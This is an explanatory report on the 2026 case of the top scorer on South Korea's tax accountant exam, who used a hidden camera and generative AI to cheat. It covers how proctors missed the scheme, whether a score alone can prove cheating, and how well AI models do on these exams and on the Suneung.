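# AI-assisted cheating in South Korean exams in 2026: the tax accountant exam and the Suneung

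## What are the Suneung and the tax accountant exam?

The Suneung is South Korea's national college entrance exam. The tax accountant exam is the two-stage state exam for a tax accountant's licence. In November 2026, a cheating case in the tax exam led the government to tighten the rules for the Suneung within days. On 15 November, the top scorer of the tax exam admitted photographing the questions with a hidden camera and getting answers from generative AI (software that produces text or other content on request), according to ABC News' *AI cheating fears spook South Korea ahead of high-stakes college entrance exam* (2026). The two stages of the tax exam had taken place in April and July, and the Suneung followed on 19 November.

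The education ministry afterwards counted 111 Suneung test-takers who had broken the rules on electronic devices, and it suspected five of them of using a device during the exam. Neither figure measures cheating with AI, because a phone forgotten in a bag breaks the rules even if nobody touches it, and someone who looks at a phone may be reading notes or a friend's message.

### The Suneung

Suneung is the short Korean name of the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). South Korea held it twice in 1993, its first year, and has held it annually since. According to data.go.kr, the government's open-data portal, officials label each exam with the year its takers enter university. The November 2026 exam is therefore the "2027" Suneung. Most test-takers are in their last year of high school. The rest are mainly graduates trying for a better score, and their share rose from 20 percent in 2011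 to 31 percent in 2023.

The exam has five periods. The timetable below comes from *2027학년도 대학수학능력시험 6월 모의평가 실시* (2026), a notice from the Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (한국교육과정평가원, KICE) about its June mock exam. The mock exam has the same subjects and number of questions as the real one.

| Period | Subject | Time | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korean | 8:40–10:00 a.m. | 45 |
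| 2 | Mathematics | 10:30 a.m.–12:10 p.m. | 30 |
| 3 | English | 1:10–2:20 p.m. | 45, of which 17 listening |
| 4 | Korean history, then up to two subjects from social studies, science or vocational studies | 2:50–4:37 p.m. | 20 in history, 20 in each other subject |
| 5 | Second foreign language or classical Chinese | 5:05–5:45 p.m. | 30 |

Only about 5 percent of those who registered for the June mock exam signed up for the fifth period, so most people finish at 4:37 p.m., after roughly eight hours including breaks.

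Every question has five options, except for about 30 percent of the mathematics questions, which ask for a short answer. Someone who sits all five periods, with two chosen subjects in the fourth, answers 210 questions, of which about 201 (96 percent) are multiple choice. An image scanner marks the answer sheets. This format is convenient for cheating because the answer to almost any question is one digit from 1 to 5, and the answers to the whole Korean paper fit into 45 digits.

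The Suneung score report gives a standard score and a percentile for Korean, mathematics and the fourth-period electives. Both depend on how everyone else did, so a student who moves up in those subjects by cheating pushes honest test-takers down.

In South Korea, jobs, social standing and even marriage prospects can depend on which university a person attended, according to ABC News. South Korean universities planned to admit 345,717 students for 2027, according to 대교협's *2027학년도 대학입학전형시행계획 발표* (2025), a release from the national council of universities. Asiae's *2027 University Admissions Announced* reported that early admission, which rests mainly on school records, accounts for 80.3 percent of the places. Regular admission, which rests mainly on the Suneung, accounts for only 19.7 percent, or about 68,000 places. The exam matters most to students competing for the most sought-after universities,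 which are concentrated in the Seoul area, where the regular share is higher. Many early-admission programmes also require minimum Suneung grades.

South Korea adjusts working hours, transport and flights for the Suneung. In 2026, 551,864 people had registered to take it at 1,312 test centres, and all takeoffs and landings were to stop from 1:05 to 1:40 p.m. so that planes would not drown out the English listening test, according to The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026). EconoTimes' *South Korea Delays Market Open as Exam Flight Pause Affects 130 Flights* (2026) adds that the stock exchange planned to open an hour late, at 10 a.m. 유 (2026), in *내일 수능날, 출근 시간·출근길 대중교통 대수는?*, describes other planned measures. The government would ask offices and companies to start work at 10 a.m. or later. Seoul would run 27 extra subway services in the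 morning and keep 15 spare trains ready. Cars would have to stop 200 metres short of each test centre, and the army would pause artillery fire and tank movements during the listening test.

KICE and the education ministry share responsibility for the Suneung. KICE writes the questions, marks the answer sheets and issues the scores, which are due on 11 December for the 2026 exam. It also publishes each year's detailed exam plan, including examples of banned items. The ministry is accountable for how the exam is run. Its minister took the exam-day plan to the cabinet, and it sends an official to each of the 85 test districts to help oversee the delivery and storage of the papers. It also gives the regional education offices their instructions on dealing with cheating.

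### The tax accountant exam

The 2026 tax accountant exam was the 63rd. Its first stage, on 25 April, had 160 multiple-choice questions in four subjects, including public finance and an introduction to tax law. The second stage, in July, was a written exam worth 800 marks, with two papers in accounting and two in tax law. Two supervisors watched each room where the top scorer sat the exam, according to 이 (2026), in *세무사 수석, AI 이용 부정행위 자수⋯감독관 앞에서도 사용했다*.

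To pass the first stage, a candidate needs an average of 60 out of 100 and at least 40 in every subject. The second stage has the same thresholds, but few people average 60. When too few do, candidates with no paper under 40 pass in order of their marks until at least a minimum number have passed. A National Tax Service committee set that minimum at 700 for 2026, according to Asiae's *Minimum Number of Certified Tax Accountant Passers Set at 700 This Year* (2026). The pass line was an average of 49.75, according to 김 (2026), in *'AI 안경 사용 의혹' 논란의 세무사 시험⋯차석 합격자 교재 필기 상태 '화제'*. In total, 722 people passed, 22 more than the minimum, according to 이데일리's *‘AI 커닝’ 세무사 수석, 시험 무효처리 ‘초읽기’…추가합격자는?* (2026).

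The 40-mark rule can eliminate most candidates. In 2021, 4,597 people sat the second stage, and 3,254 of them failed because they scored under 40 in the first tax law paper. These figures come from *2021년 제 58회 세무사 2차 시험의 불공정을 규탄한다* (2021), a protest by the campaign group 경제민주주의21, which considered that year's exam unfair and said 2021 was far out of line with earlier years. The figures still give an idea of the exam's size and of how hard the written second stage can be, even for people who have passed the first.

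The Human Resources Development Service of Korea (HRDK, 한국산업인력공단), a public agency, runs the tax accountant exam and many other professional exams. The law on each profession delegates this power to HRDK, according to its schedule for 2026, *2026년도 국가전문자격시험 시행일정(안) 사전공고* (2025). The National Tax Service approves the plan for the tax exam, and after the confession HRDK had to work with the tax service and the finance ministry to get the top scorer's pass cancelled.

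### How a camera and an AI can answer a printed question

Cheating in an exam room used to require a person who knew the answers, whether a stronger candidate at the next desk or an accomplice outside. Generative AI removes the need for that person. Current models can read the question, the options and any diagram from a photograph of an exam page and return an answer, often in well under a minute.

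A test-taker photographs the page with a small camera. A phone, or another device with a mobile or Wi-Fi connection, sends the image to an AI service running on remote computers. The answer comes back over the same connection, and the test-taker reads it on a screen or hears it through a tiny speaker. Some weaker models can run on a phone without a connection, so cutting off the network would not stop every form of this cheating.

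The type of question also affects how often a cheating test-taker has to look at a hidden screen. A multiple-choice answer takes one glance, but a written paper takes many, because the test-taker has to read a long reply and copy it out by hand. In July, two supervisors per room did not catch this, though it might seem much easier to spot than a single glance.

Smart glasses combine most of these parts in one object that people have an ordinary reason to wear. They look like normal glasses but can take photos, search for information, make calls and translate. *Amid 'Cheating Alert' for AI Glasses* (Kim, 2026) describes some models on which an AI analyses what the camera sees and shows the result on the lens. Others have no display and work by voice, which seems much less useful in a silent exam room.

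By the summer of 2026, AI glasses were an ordinary consumer product in South Korea. Shoppers could try on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in central Seoul, and Samsung unveiled its own pair on 22 July, according to Jung's *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (2026).

AI glasses seem hard to spot, at least the newer models, though people disagree about this. Samsung's pair is slim and light, and Jung calls it hard to tell from ordinary glasses. A high school teacher whom Kim interviewed in June already could not tell AI glasses from the fashion glasses that students wear. But education minister Choi Kyo-jin told parliament in November that proctors would be able to recognise them, and ABC News describes the typical pair as having thick, horn-rimmed frames. In September 2025, Chung-Ang University's medical school told supervisors to look out for unusually thick frames and for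 examinees who kept handling them.

### The device rules before November 2026

The ban on electronic devices in the Suneung was a response to a scandal in November 2004, when groups of test-takers used mobile phones to share answers during the exam. In the most notorious case, in the south-western city of Gwangju, strong students signalled their answers to helpers outside, who texted them to other candidates in the exam rooms. From the following year, merely having a phone or other electronic device during the exam counted as cheating.

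In practice, the ban has depended on test-takers handing over their devices. Under KICE's timetable, proctors enter the room at 8:10 a.m., half an hour before the first paper, to check identities and collect phones.

Education authorities added smart glasses to their written exam rules in the summer of 2026, after candidates in other exams had been caught wearing them. On 16 June the education ministry wrote to all 17 regional education offices about school exams. The offices then told schools to list AI glasses as banned items and to watch for students who often touched the arms of their glasses, Kim reports. If a proctor became suspicious, the glasses were to be checked after the exam. KICE's plan for the Suneung followed on 30 June. It added AI glasses to the examples of banned devices and, for the first time, put advice on recognising them into the proctors' manual, according to *2027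 수능 11월 19일 시행* (김, 2026).

The Suneung already banned all electronic devices, and the ministry's position was that AI glasses are electronic devices just like smartphones. The new measure was telling proctors what to look for.

HRDK also had metal detectors ready and had trained supervisors to deal with smart glasses and similar devices, 이 reports. By November it had supervisors who dealt only with AI cheating, whom it called "AI inspectors", according to 김 (2026), in *'AI 부정행위' 세무사 수석, 합격 취소 추진⋯공단 "업무방해로 고소*.

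The Suneung rules were hard to enforce, partly because supervisors cannot search a test-taker's belongings without consent, according to ABC News. Teachers told Kim they feared complaints from parents, or even being reported for emotional abuse, if they checked a student's glasses and found an ordinary pair. A ministry official replied that following the guidelines should not be much of a burden. That may be true of collecting phones at the start of the day, but it does not really address the difficulty of deciding during an exam whether to accuse someone. That summer's advice was also mostly about glasses, whereas the top scorer on the tax accountant exam says he used a miniature camera and a phone.

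## How did the top scorer of the tax accountant exam cheat?

The top scorer, Han, told police that he photographed the questions with a miniature camera inside a correction tape dispenser. He said generative AI on a laptop at his home generated the answers, which he read on a tiny monitor in the exam room. Almost everything known about the method comes from Han, and his first public account differed from what he told police. He confessed on 15 November, 18 days after HRDK announced the results. Until then, most people who suspected him thought he had worn smart glasses.

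### The results and Han's posts

On 28 October, HRDK published the list of successful candidates. Han, 34, had passed both stages at his first attempt. In April he scored 397.5 out of 400 on the multiple-choice stage, missing one of the 160 questions in public finance and none in tax law, accounting or commercial law. In July he scored 663 out of 800, the highest total in the written stage. He scored 192 and 190 out of 200 in the two accounting papers, but 114 and 167 in the two tax law papers, according to 안 (2026), in *'99.38점' 세무사 수석에 AI 안경 의혹 확산…"2차시험 답안지 검토 중"(종합2보)*.

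Hardly anyone who prepares people for the exam seemed to know the top scorer. An official at a large academy in Seoul's Gangnam district, which had taught the runner-up, did not know who he was. People who went to a reception for the successful candidates had not seen him either, according to *세무사 시험 수석합격자 인터뷰 떴다* (채, 2026).

Han kept a blog under the name 세무냥이 (roughly "tax kitty"), where he posted his pass certificate and an account of how he had passed. He also posted his scores in an online community for tax accountants and said he had studied on his own, according to Jung (2026), in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*. Jung says these posts drew the scrutiny that led to the confession. Prokerala's *Top scorer in tax accountant exam turns himself in over AI-assisted cheating* (2026), which relays the Yonhap news agency, instead traces the suspicion to scores Han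 revealed in a media interview. Jung's version fits the order of events better, at least if Yonhap meant the interview of 11 November, because suspicions were already spreading when the reporter called Han that night to ask about them.

The posts mattered because Han's first-stage score was the one that looked impossible, and HRDK does not announce a top scorer for that stage. If he had not posted it, the public might have known only that somebody had scored 663 out of 800 in July. HRDK's marking statistics would still have included a single perfect score in tax law, but without a name.

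### Why people suspected smart glasses

The accusations began on Blind, an app where employees post anonymously, and DC Inside, a large web forum. AsiaOne's *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026) describes "months of speculation", but 안 writes that the speculation began after the results came out on 28 October, which would mean it lasted less than three weeks.

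Most of the argument was about the first-stage tax law paper, in which Han had 100 and the average was about 30. A DC Inside user compared this to running 100 metres in five seconds. Others pointed to July, when the same man had earned only 57 percent of the marks in one of the tax law papers. (How much a score can prove is a question for the next section.)

Online critics immediately guessed that Han had used AI glasses. The guess was understandable, since education authorities had been warning about the glasses since June and the new advice to proctors was about to be tested at the Suneung. But nobody had seen Han wearing a pair, and if Han's confession is accurate, the guess was wrong about the device. The critics were still right that a machine had answered the questions.

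### Han's denials

A reporter from the Korea Economic Daily, a business newspaper, phoned Han on the night of 11 November and talked to him for about 34 minutes. Han sounded flustered at first and said he had not known in any detail what people were writing about him. He then called the accusation absurd and said he did not see why he should have to explain himself. He said other people had got perfect scores in the Suneung and in the Legal Education Eligibility Test (LEET), the entrance exam for law schools, and asked why a high score in the tax exam should make him a suspect.

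According to 채, he argued, among other things, that nobody would bother to study if AI glasses could answer the questions. He also said that he had not known all the answers, and that he had skipped the hard questions, come back to them, and crossed out options until one was left.

Kim Jae-hwan, a lawyer and tax accountant, was unimpressed by Han's explanation, since everyone uses elimination in multiple-choice exams. Kim thought it suggested that Han did not understand how hard the exam was. Kim then tried the 40 tax law questions on camera and got 15 right in about 40 minutes, many of them by guessing (김, 2026, *현직 세무사, 직접 시험 문제 풀더니 "100점은 신의 영역"⋯몇 점 나왔길래?*).

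Han also doubted that AI was good or fast enough. He said that while studying he had sometimes waited five minutes for an AI to answer a question about case law. He might take the accusation more seriously if an AI had scored 100 on the actual first-stage questions within minutes, but as far as he could see nobody had tried this. But by the evening of 12 November, DC Inside users were sharing a case in which an AI model called Fable had scored 100 on exam questions. On 14 November, a technology YouTuber with 950,000 subscribers posted a video of an attempt at the tax exam in AI glasses that scored 400 out of 400, according to *‘AI안경 낀 유튜버’ 세무사 시험쳤더니 ‘400점 만점’…“무섭다. 시험 이대로 괜찮나* (김, 2026). No proctor was watching the YouTuber, so the video showed that AI could answer the questions but not how someone could use it unseen.

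His last argument was that even if everything people said about April were true, it would not explain the second stage in July, when he had to write out his answers by hand. This was probably his best point, because written answers are much harder to copy unseen. Four days later, he admitted that he had cheated in July too.

Han's denial that he had used AI glasses may have been literally true. But he also told the reporter that he had done nothing wrong, and complained that people were going too far by casting suspicion on others who had passed. *AI 안경 논란, 세무사 수석 한 씨가 마침내 내놓은 '해명'* (김, 2026) reports that by 12 November his blog had drawn more than 80,000 visitors in a day and he had closed the comments.

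### HRDK's statement of 13 November

The National Tax Service had begun looking into the case by 12 November, and HRDK had given Han's written answers from July to outside experts to compare with other candidates' answers. The tax accountants' professional association wanted an official investigation.

On 13 November, HRDK said it had found nothing irregular in its records of how the exam was run and marked. The four people who supervised Han had also told HRDK that they remembered nothing suspicious. The classrooms had no CCTV, so HRDK had no good way of checking what had happened there.

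The statement was accurate as far as anyone knows, but it was weak evidence that Han was honest. HRDK had marked his answers correctly, but its records would look the same whether he worked out the answers himself or got them from a laptop. The review of his written answers could have revealed more, since AI prose might resemble other AI prose or differ from what candidates usually write. Han confessed before HRDK announced a result.

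On the same day, the prime minister promised a thorough investigation, which might include asking the police to step in. Han hired a lawyer, Lee Don-ho, who said on Instagram that Han would help establish the facts.

### The confession

In a video posted on Lee's YouTube channel on the morning of Sunday, 15 November, Han said, "I cheated on the tax accountant examination," and apologised to the people he had harmed. He admitted cheating in both stages. He had also sent a written confession to the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency, which opened an investigation the same day. At about 10 p.m. his lawyer brought the police a miniature camera, a laptop, a phone and other equipment, according to 김 (2026), *“AI 글라스·이어폰 없어”…세무사 시험 수석, 초소형 카메라·노트북·휴대폰 등 제출*. The video had 1.7 million views within 24 hours, according to 원 (2026), *세무사 수석 합격자는 왜 변호사의 유튜브에서 사과했을까*.

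It is not clear why he changed his mind between Wednesday night and Sunday morning. The experts' review and the prospect of a police investigation may both have contributed.

The accusations concerned the tax exam, but Han said he had cheated the same way in the first stage of another exam, the one for certified public accountants. A different body, the Financial Supervisory Service, runs that exam, which licenses accountants who audit companies. The first stage normally takes place in late February or early March. If Han meant the 2026 exam, he had already used the method undetected before the tax exam in April.

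His explanation was partly about money. He had left a company job to start his own business, then struggled with rising costs, which he linked to the war in Ukraine. He wanted to earn more, and he said he "hated seeing myself disappoint my parents" after giving up a good job. He thought becoming a licensed tax accountant would make them proud, but not knowing how many years it would take made him extremely anxious.

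The suspect gave these reasons on his lawyer's channel, so they deserve some caution. They are plausible reasons for wanting the licence, but they don't explain why he aimed for nearly full marks when an average of 60 would have got him through the first stage.

### The method

Han only outlined his method in the video. He said he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent them to an AI and checked the answers on a smartphone. He declined to give more detail because he did not want anyone to copy him.

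On 17 November, the day police questioned Han, 이데일리 reported that he had also admitted using a modified calculator. The next day, *‘세무냥이’ 1천 원짜리 수정테이프에 초소형 카메라 숨겼다* (서, 2026) described the rest of the equipment, based on Han's written statements to police and other authorities. A later Yonhap report, carried in The Korea Times' *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam* (2026), matches this account on nearly every point.

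According to these reports, Han photographed the exam paper with the camera in the correction tape dispenser. He then pressed a button on the calculator, and his smartphone sent the picture to the laptop at home. Generative AI on the laptop solved the questions, and the answers appeared on the tiny monitor. He copied them onto his answer sheet.

| Step | Han's video, 15 November | Han's statements to police, as the press reported them |
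|---|---|---|
| Photographing the questions | A miniature camera | A miniature camera in a correction tape dispenser |
| Sending the pictures | No details | A modified calculator triggered the transmission, by smartphone, to a laptop at home |
| Solving the questions | AI | Generative AI on the laptop |
| Reading the answers | A smartphone | A separate, tiny monitor |

The reports differ slightly on what the calculator did. Yonhap describes it as the trigger for sending the pictures. In 서's account, Han also used it to start the AI and as a kind of relay for the questions and answers. It was useful because the tax exam allows candidates to bring a calculator, and pressing its buttons during an accounting paper looks normal.

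The more important difference is whether Han read the answers on a phone or a monitor. The two versions may not contradict each other, since he was deliberately vague in the video and both involve a phone. But to read the answers on a phone, he would have had to look repeatedly at the one object that every proctor knows to watch for. A tiny separate screen better explains why four proctors noticed nothing. The monitor version seems more likely for that reason, and because he gave it in formal statements.

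On the day of the confession, 서울신문 (2026) gave a third version in *초소형 카메라로 문제 찍어 전송… AI가 풀고 이어폰으로 정답 전달*, reporting that the answers had reached Han through a tiny earphone. The next day's reports on the devices Han's side had handed in ruled out both earphones and AI glasses, and the accounts based on his statements do not mention an earphone.

### What is still unknown

Neither Han nor the police have publicly named the AI model. It is also unclear whether the model ran on the laptop or the laptop sent the questions to an online service. Either way, the pictures had to get from the exam room to Han's home, so the method depended on a working connection in the room.

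Nobody has publicly established whether he had help. Reporters asked him on 17 November whether he had acted alone and how he had prepared the equipment, but he did not answer, according to The Korea Times' *Top scorer of tax accountant exam apologizes for cheating before police questioning* (2026). He also did not answer when reporters asked again about an accomplice on 3 December.

The reported method does not need an accomplice, and 서 reports that Han wrote the software for the scheme himself. Someone at the laptop could still have checked the answers or dealt with a breakdown. *경찰, 'AI 부정행위' 세무사 수석 합격자 수사* (강, 2026) reports that police planned to check the devices for signs of an accomplice.

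However, investigators may have to rely on Han's word for some of the steps if parts of the devices are missing or no longer work. In the video he promised to hand over the equipment that "remained", which suggests that some was already gone. Police later said that some of what he submitted was partly damaged, and gave this as a reason for wanting to arrest him. When reporters asked why he had destroyed the devices, he did not reply.

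It is also unclear how much of the written exam the AI answered. Han has admitted that he cheated in July, but he has not said publicly which answers he copied. In his interview on 11 November, he said that when he did not know something in the first tax law paper, he wrote around the key terms in the hope of partial marks. This could be true even if he was cheating, because copying several pages of legal reasoning from a tiny screen must be slow, and he may have had to fill the gaps himself. But he was still denying everything when he said it, so it is weak evidence.

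He does seem to have rehearsed. In the video he promised to tell investigators how he had "prepared and practiced".

### Why the proctors noticed nothing

Han sat near the front in both stages of the exam. In April he was in the centre of the second row, and in July he was in the centre of the first row, directly in front of a proctor. Each room had two proctors, and all four told HRDK that they had seen nothing suspicious.

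The proctors' memories are imperfect evidence. The suspicions arose only after the results came out, so HRDK was asking about a candidate they had seen about four months earlier, or nearly seven months earlier for those who worked in April. A proctor who had briefly wondered about the candidate's correction tape would probably have forgotten it by then. But HRDK also found nothing irregular in the exam records, so it seems likely that the proctors missed the cheating entirely.

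Proctors probably missed the cheating mainly because there was very little to see. They look for forbidden objects and strange behaviour. According to Han, the camera was inside an object commonly used in written exams, and the controls were on a calculator he was allowed to have. Reaching for either would not look strange, even from two metres away, so a front-row seat would not have helped proctors much.

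HRDK had also prepared for a different device, smart glasses. As 이 points out, its metal detectors and training did not catch Han's combination of a camera and a phone. A metal detector is not much use against a modified calculator, because an ordinary calculator contains metal too. It might have found the phone if Han was carrying it and somebody had scanned him, but the public accounts do not establish whether he had it on him or whether he was scanned.

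The failure is more striking given the pace of the first stage, in which candidates have 80 minutes for the 80 questions in public finance and tax law. Han had to take the pictures, wait for the AI and copy the answers without falling behind, while appearing to work normally.

The written stage is even harder to explain, because he needed far more text from the monitor and a proctor was right in front of him. It is not publicly known where he kept the monitor. If it was close to his papers, the proctor could have mistaken a glance at it for a glance at the question, but this is a guess.

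After the exam, HRDK had even less evidence, with only the answers and marks and no video of the rooms or report from a proctor. Jung asks whether the cheating would have been discovered if Han had got a less conspicuous score or drawn less attention to himself. He could have got 60 of the 160 first-stage questions wrong, spread evenly over the four subjects, and still passed. With that score, he would not have stood out among the 3,050 people who reached the written stage.

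## Can a score show that someone cheated with AI?

A score can be strange enough to justify an investigation, but it cannot prove by itself that someone cheated, let alone that AI supplied the answers. Han's marks were extremely suspicious, but their strength as evidence of cheating depended on how many honest candidates could have earned them, which nobody knew.

### Han's marks

| Stage | Paper | Han's marks | Percentage |
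|---|---|---|---|
| First (April) | Public finance | 97.5 of 100 | 97.5 |
| | Introduction to tax law | 100 of 100 | 100 |
| | Introduction to accounting | 100 of 100 | 100 |
| | Commercial law | 100 of 100 | 100 |
| | **Total** | **397.5 of 400** | **99.4** |
| Second (July) | Accounting 1 | 192 of 200 | 96 |
| | Accounting 2 | 190 of 200 | 95 |
| | Tax law 1 | 114 of 200 | 57 |
| | Tax law 2 | 167 of 200 | 83.5 |
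| | **Total** | **663 of 800** | **82.9** |

안 reports that Han's first-stage average of 99.375 appears to be the highest in the exam's history. The top scorers of 2024 and 2025 averaged 85.625 and 81.875 in their first stages. The best first-stage average in the four years before Han was about 93, according to 박 (2026), in *3명→42명"…'AI 커닝 의혹' 속 변리사 2차 고득점자도 1년 새 급증*.

The tax law paper stands out most. Its 16,856 takers averaged 30.18, about ten points more than blind guessing among five options would give, and 74 percent of them scored under 40. Among the 3,050 people who passed the first stage, 32 scored in the 70s in tax law, one scored in the 80s, none scored in the 90s, and one, Han, scored 100. However, one candidate scored 90 or more in 2024, according to 양 (2026), in *AI에 세무사 회계학개론 풀게 했더니 ‘100점’…고득점자 33배 급증*.

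In the written stage Han averaged 82.875, against a pass line of 49.75. The best candidate of 2025 had averaged 70.62.

Han's 57 percent in the first written tax law paper, which online critics found suspicious, seems weaker evidence than the 100. Writing a legal argument is a different skill from answering multiple-choice questions, and 57 percent was well above the average needed to pass. The critics also noticed that Han did best in the accounting papers, which are mostly calculation. Either copying from an AI or being good at accounting could explain that.

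### How unlikely was the score?

Suppose a candidate has the same chance, p, of answering each of the 160 questions correctly, and that the questions are independent, so that getting one right doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least 159 correct answers is then

p¹⁶⁰ + 160 × p¹⁵⁹ × (1 − p).

The first term is the chance of getting every question right, and the second is the chance of getting exactly one wrong, which can happen in 160 ways.

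| Chance on each question | Chance of at least 159 out of 160 |
|---|---|
| 85.6% (the 2024 top scorer's average) | about 1 in 2.2 billion |
| 90% | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 93% (about the best average of 2022–2025) | about 1 in 8,500 |
| 95% | about 1 in 390 |
| 98% | about 17%, or 1 in 6 |

The probability of the score depends heavily on p, the chance of answering each question correctly. The score would be extremely unlikely for a candidate with a p of 90 percent, but fairly ordinary for one with a p of 98 percent. The one-in-a-million figure applies only if p is 90 percent, and the main evidence of Han's ability was the disputed score. So it would be wrong to say that there was a one-in-a-million chance that Han was honest.

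Real questions also vary widely in difficulty, unlike the ones in the example, and for a given average this makes a near-perfect score even less likely. But a candidate who happened to revise the right chapters, or who was having a good day, has a better chance on many questions at once, which makes extreme scores more common than the formula predicts.

The formula also leaves out time, and the tax law paper allows only about a minute per question. Kim Jae-hwan, the tax accountant who tried the tax law questions on camera, pointed out that more than ten of them need calculations and each of these takes up a page, 김 reports. Kim had not been studying for the exam, so his low score is weak evidence of how a well-prepared candidate would do, but it shows why people found a perfect score at that speed hard to believe.

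### Why this was not proof

To estimate the chance that a candidate with a certain score is honest, you need to know how common cheating is, as well as how likely an honest candidate is to get that score.

If 17 of the 16,856 candidates cheated, or about one in a thousand, and a tenth of cheaters got a score like Han's, cheaters would produce 1.7 such scores on average. If one honest candidate in a million could do as well, honest candidates would add only about 0.017, so a score like this would be roughly a hundred times likelier to come from a cheater than from an honest candidate. But if one honest candidate in 10,000 could do it, honest candidates would also produce about 1.7, and the score would be equally likely to come from either group.

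These inputs are invented, but past results suggest which version is more realistic. Nobody averaged even 90 in the first stage from 2023 to 2025, according to 박, and 18,708 people sat it in 2025 alone. The assumption that one honest candidate in 10,000 would average over 99 therefore looks much too high. It was reasonable to suspect cheating, but also to want more evidence than a score before cancelling someone's pass, since an exceptional candidate may appear once in a generation.

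Han's comparison with perfect scorers in the Suneung was poor, because about thirty times as many people take the Suneung and it doesn't include the tax law paper, on which most people score under 40.

The problem gets worse when an exam body screens everyone instead of investigating one person. A statistical test that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of honest people would flag 500 of 500,000 honest Suneung takers. If another 50 people cheated and the test caught 40 of them, only about 7 percent of the 540 people flagged would be guilty. In the tax exam, the same error rate would flag about 17 honest candidates.

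A stricter threshold would accuse fewer honest people but miss more cheats. If the test wrongly flagged one honest person in a million, it would probably accuse no honest person in a typical Suneung, but it might catch only cheats with results as extreme as Han's.

Even informal suspicion affects top scorers. 박 (2026) reports in *"알려지면 괜한 의심 받을라"…수능 가채점 만점자들 신원 공개 꺼려* that at least three people appear to have got full marks in the November 2026 Suneung, judging by their own marking, and that they and their parents do not want to be named. In earlier years such students told the press how they had studied. This year they seem to fear being accused of using AI.

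### Could AI have earned these marks?

For the first stage, almost certainly. AI models could probably have passed it at least a year before Han sat it.

The earlier evidence comes from KMMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a set of test questions for comparing AI models) presented in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) built it from the latest exams for 14 South Korean professional licences. It has 2,822 multiple-choice questions, 238 of them from the tax accountant exam. The researchers took the questions from official files, had people check the text for errors, and applied each licence's pass rules, which are usually the same as those for the first stage of the tax exam.

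OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.09 percent, and passed 10 of the 14 exams. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 77.70 percent when it reasoned at length before answering, and passed 12. No model passed the exams for accountants or judicial scriveners (who prepare legal documents), so Claude must have passed all the others, including the tax accountant exam.

However, a passing score is far below 99 percent, and the models' main weakness was Korean law. Several models scored over 85 percent on the pharmacist exam but failed because of its law subject. This matters for Han's case because people found the perfect mark in tax law hardest to believe.

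A better test of whether AI could have done it in April 2026 came from the office of Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker. The office gave Claude models images of the actual first-stage papers, without answers or explanations, had each model try once, and marked the results with HRDK's final answer key. 양 reports these scores:

| Model | Released | Accounting | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 25 | not reported |
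| Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 62.5 | not reported |
| Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 75 | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 each | not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 100 | 72.5, or 100 after checking statutes |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 100 | 100 |

The Opus 4.7 row is the most informative because Anthropic released the model nine days before the exam, so it cannot have learned the questions in training. Working from the exam paper alone, it got 11 of the 40 tax law questions wrong. When Hwang's office told it to look up the relevant statutes before answering each question, it got all 40 right. A candidate with the right software could therefore have got a perfect tax law score in April, but photographing the page and asking for an answer might not have been enough.

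Nobody has said publicly whether Han's model could look things up. The test also covered only two of the four first-stage papers, and each model made only one attempt, which is little evidence of how reliably it would repeat the result. Fable 5.2's scores are also weaker evidence about April because the questions were already public when Anthropic released it, so they may have been in its training data.

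Speed would not have been a serious obstacle with today's models. The latest ones answered the 40 accounting questions in about a minute and a half. Models from April may have been slower, especially if they checked statutes.

The office ran the same kind of test on the July 2026 LEET. Given only the exam paper, Fable 5, which came out 40 days before that exam, got all 30 verbal questions and 39 of the 40 reasoning questions right. After studying three years of past papers and splitting up the questions, it also got the remaining question right.

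Han's written marks are harder to assess. KMMLU-Pro and Hwang's test use multiple-choice questions, so neither shows that a model could have written answers worth 663 marks. The accounting papers involve a lot of calculation, which current models do well. It is less clear that they could do well in tax law, where the reasoning has to satisfy a grader.

### AI on the Suneung

Models had also reached full marks on parts of the Suneung before 2026. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) copied out all 46 mathematics questions within two hours of their release in November 2025 and gave them to 24 models, so that none could have seen them before. OpenAI's GPT-5 models got 100 in some settings, and three other companies' models scored above 97. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, which can run on a good laptop, got 95.7.

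They found that models did consistently better with typed text than with images, but a cheater's hidden camera can only supply images. Making GPT-5 reason for longer raised its score from 82.6 to 100, but it also produced about four times as much text, so a cheater would wait longer for answers.

A year later, the best models scored at or near full marks. Gu Yu-gyeom, a developer at Soonchunhyang University, ran models on every elective in Korean and mathematics, as well as English, history and 17 social studies and science subjects, and scaled the results to 450 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon got all 450, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 got 449.3, and the best South Korean model, LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, got 414.7, according to *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026). The models had no search or calculator, but Gu typed in the questions and attached only the figures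 as images, which is easier than reading a photograph of the whole page.

Journalists' tests were closer to what an ordinary user would do. The news agency Newsis uploaded the exam files to GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered every Korean, mathematics and English reading question correctly in 2 minutes 44 seconds (김, 2026, *"수능 풀어서 정답 알려줘" 챗GPT 시키자…3분 만에 국·영·수 풀어 '만점'*). Another run with a paid version of ChatGPT produced some wrong answers.

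Free tools were less consistent. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) tested the free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, and it answered 71 of 74 questions correctly. Free ChatGPT answered all 28 English reading questions correctly but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions. The paid Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 correctly.

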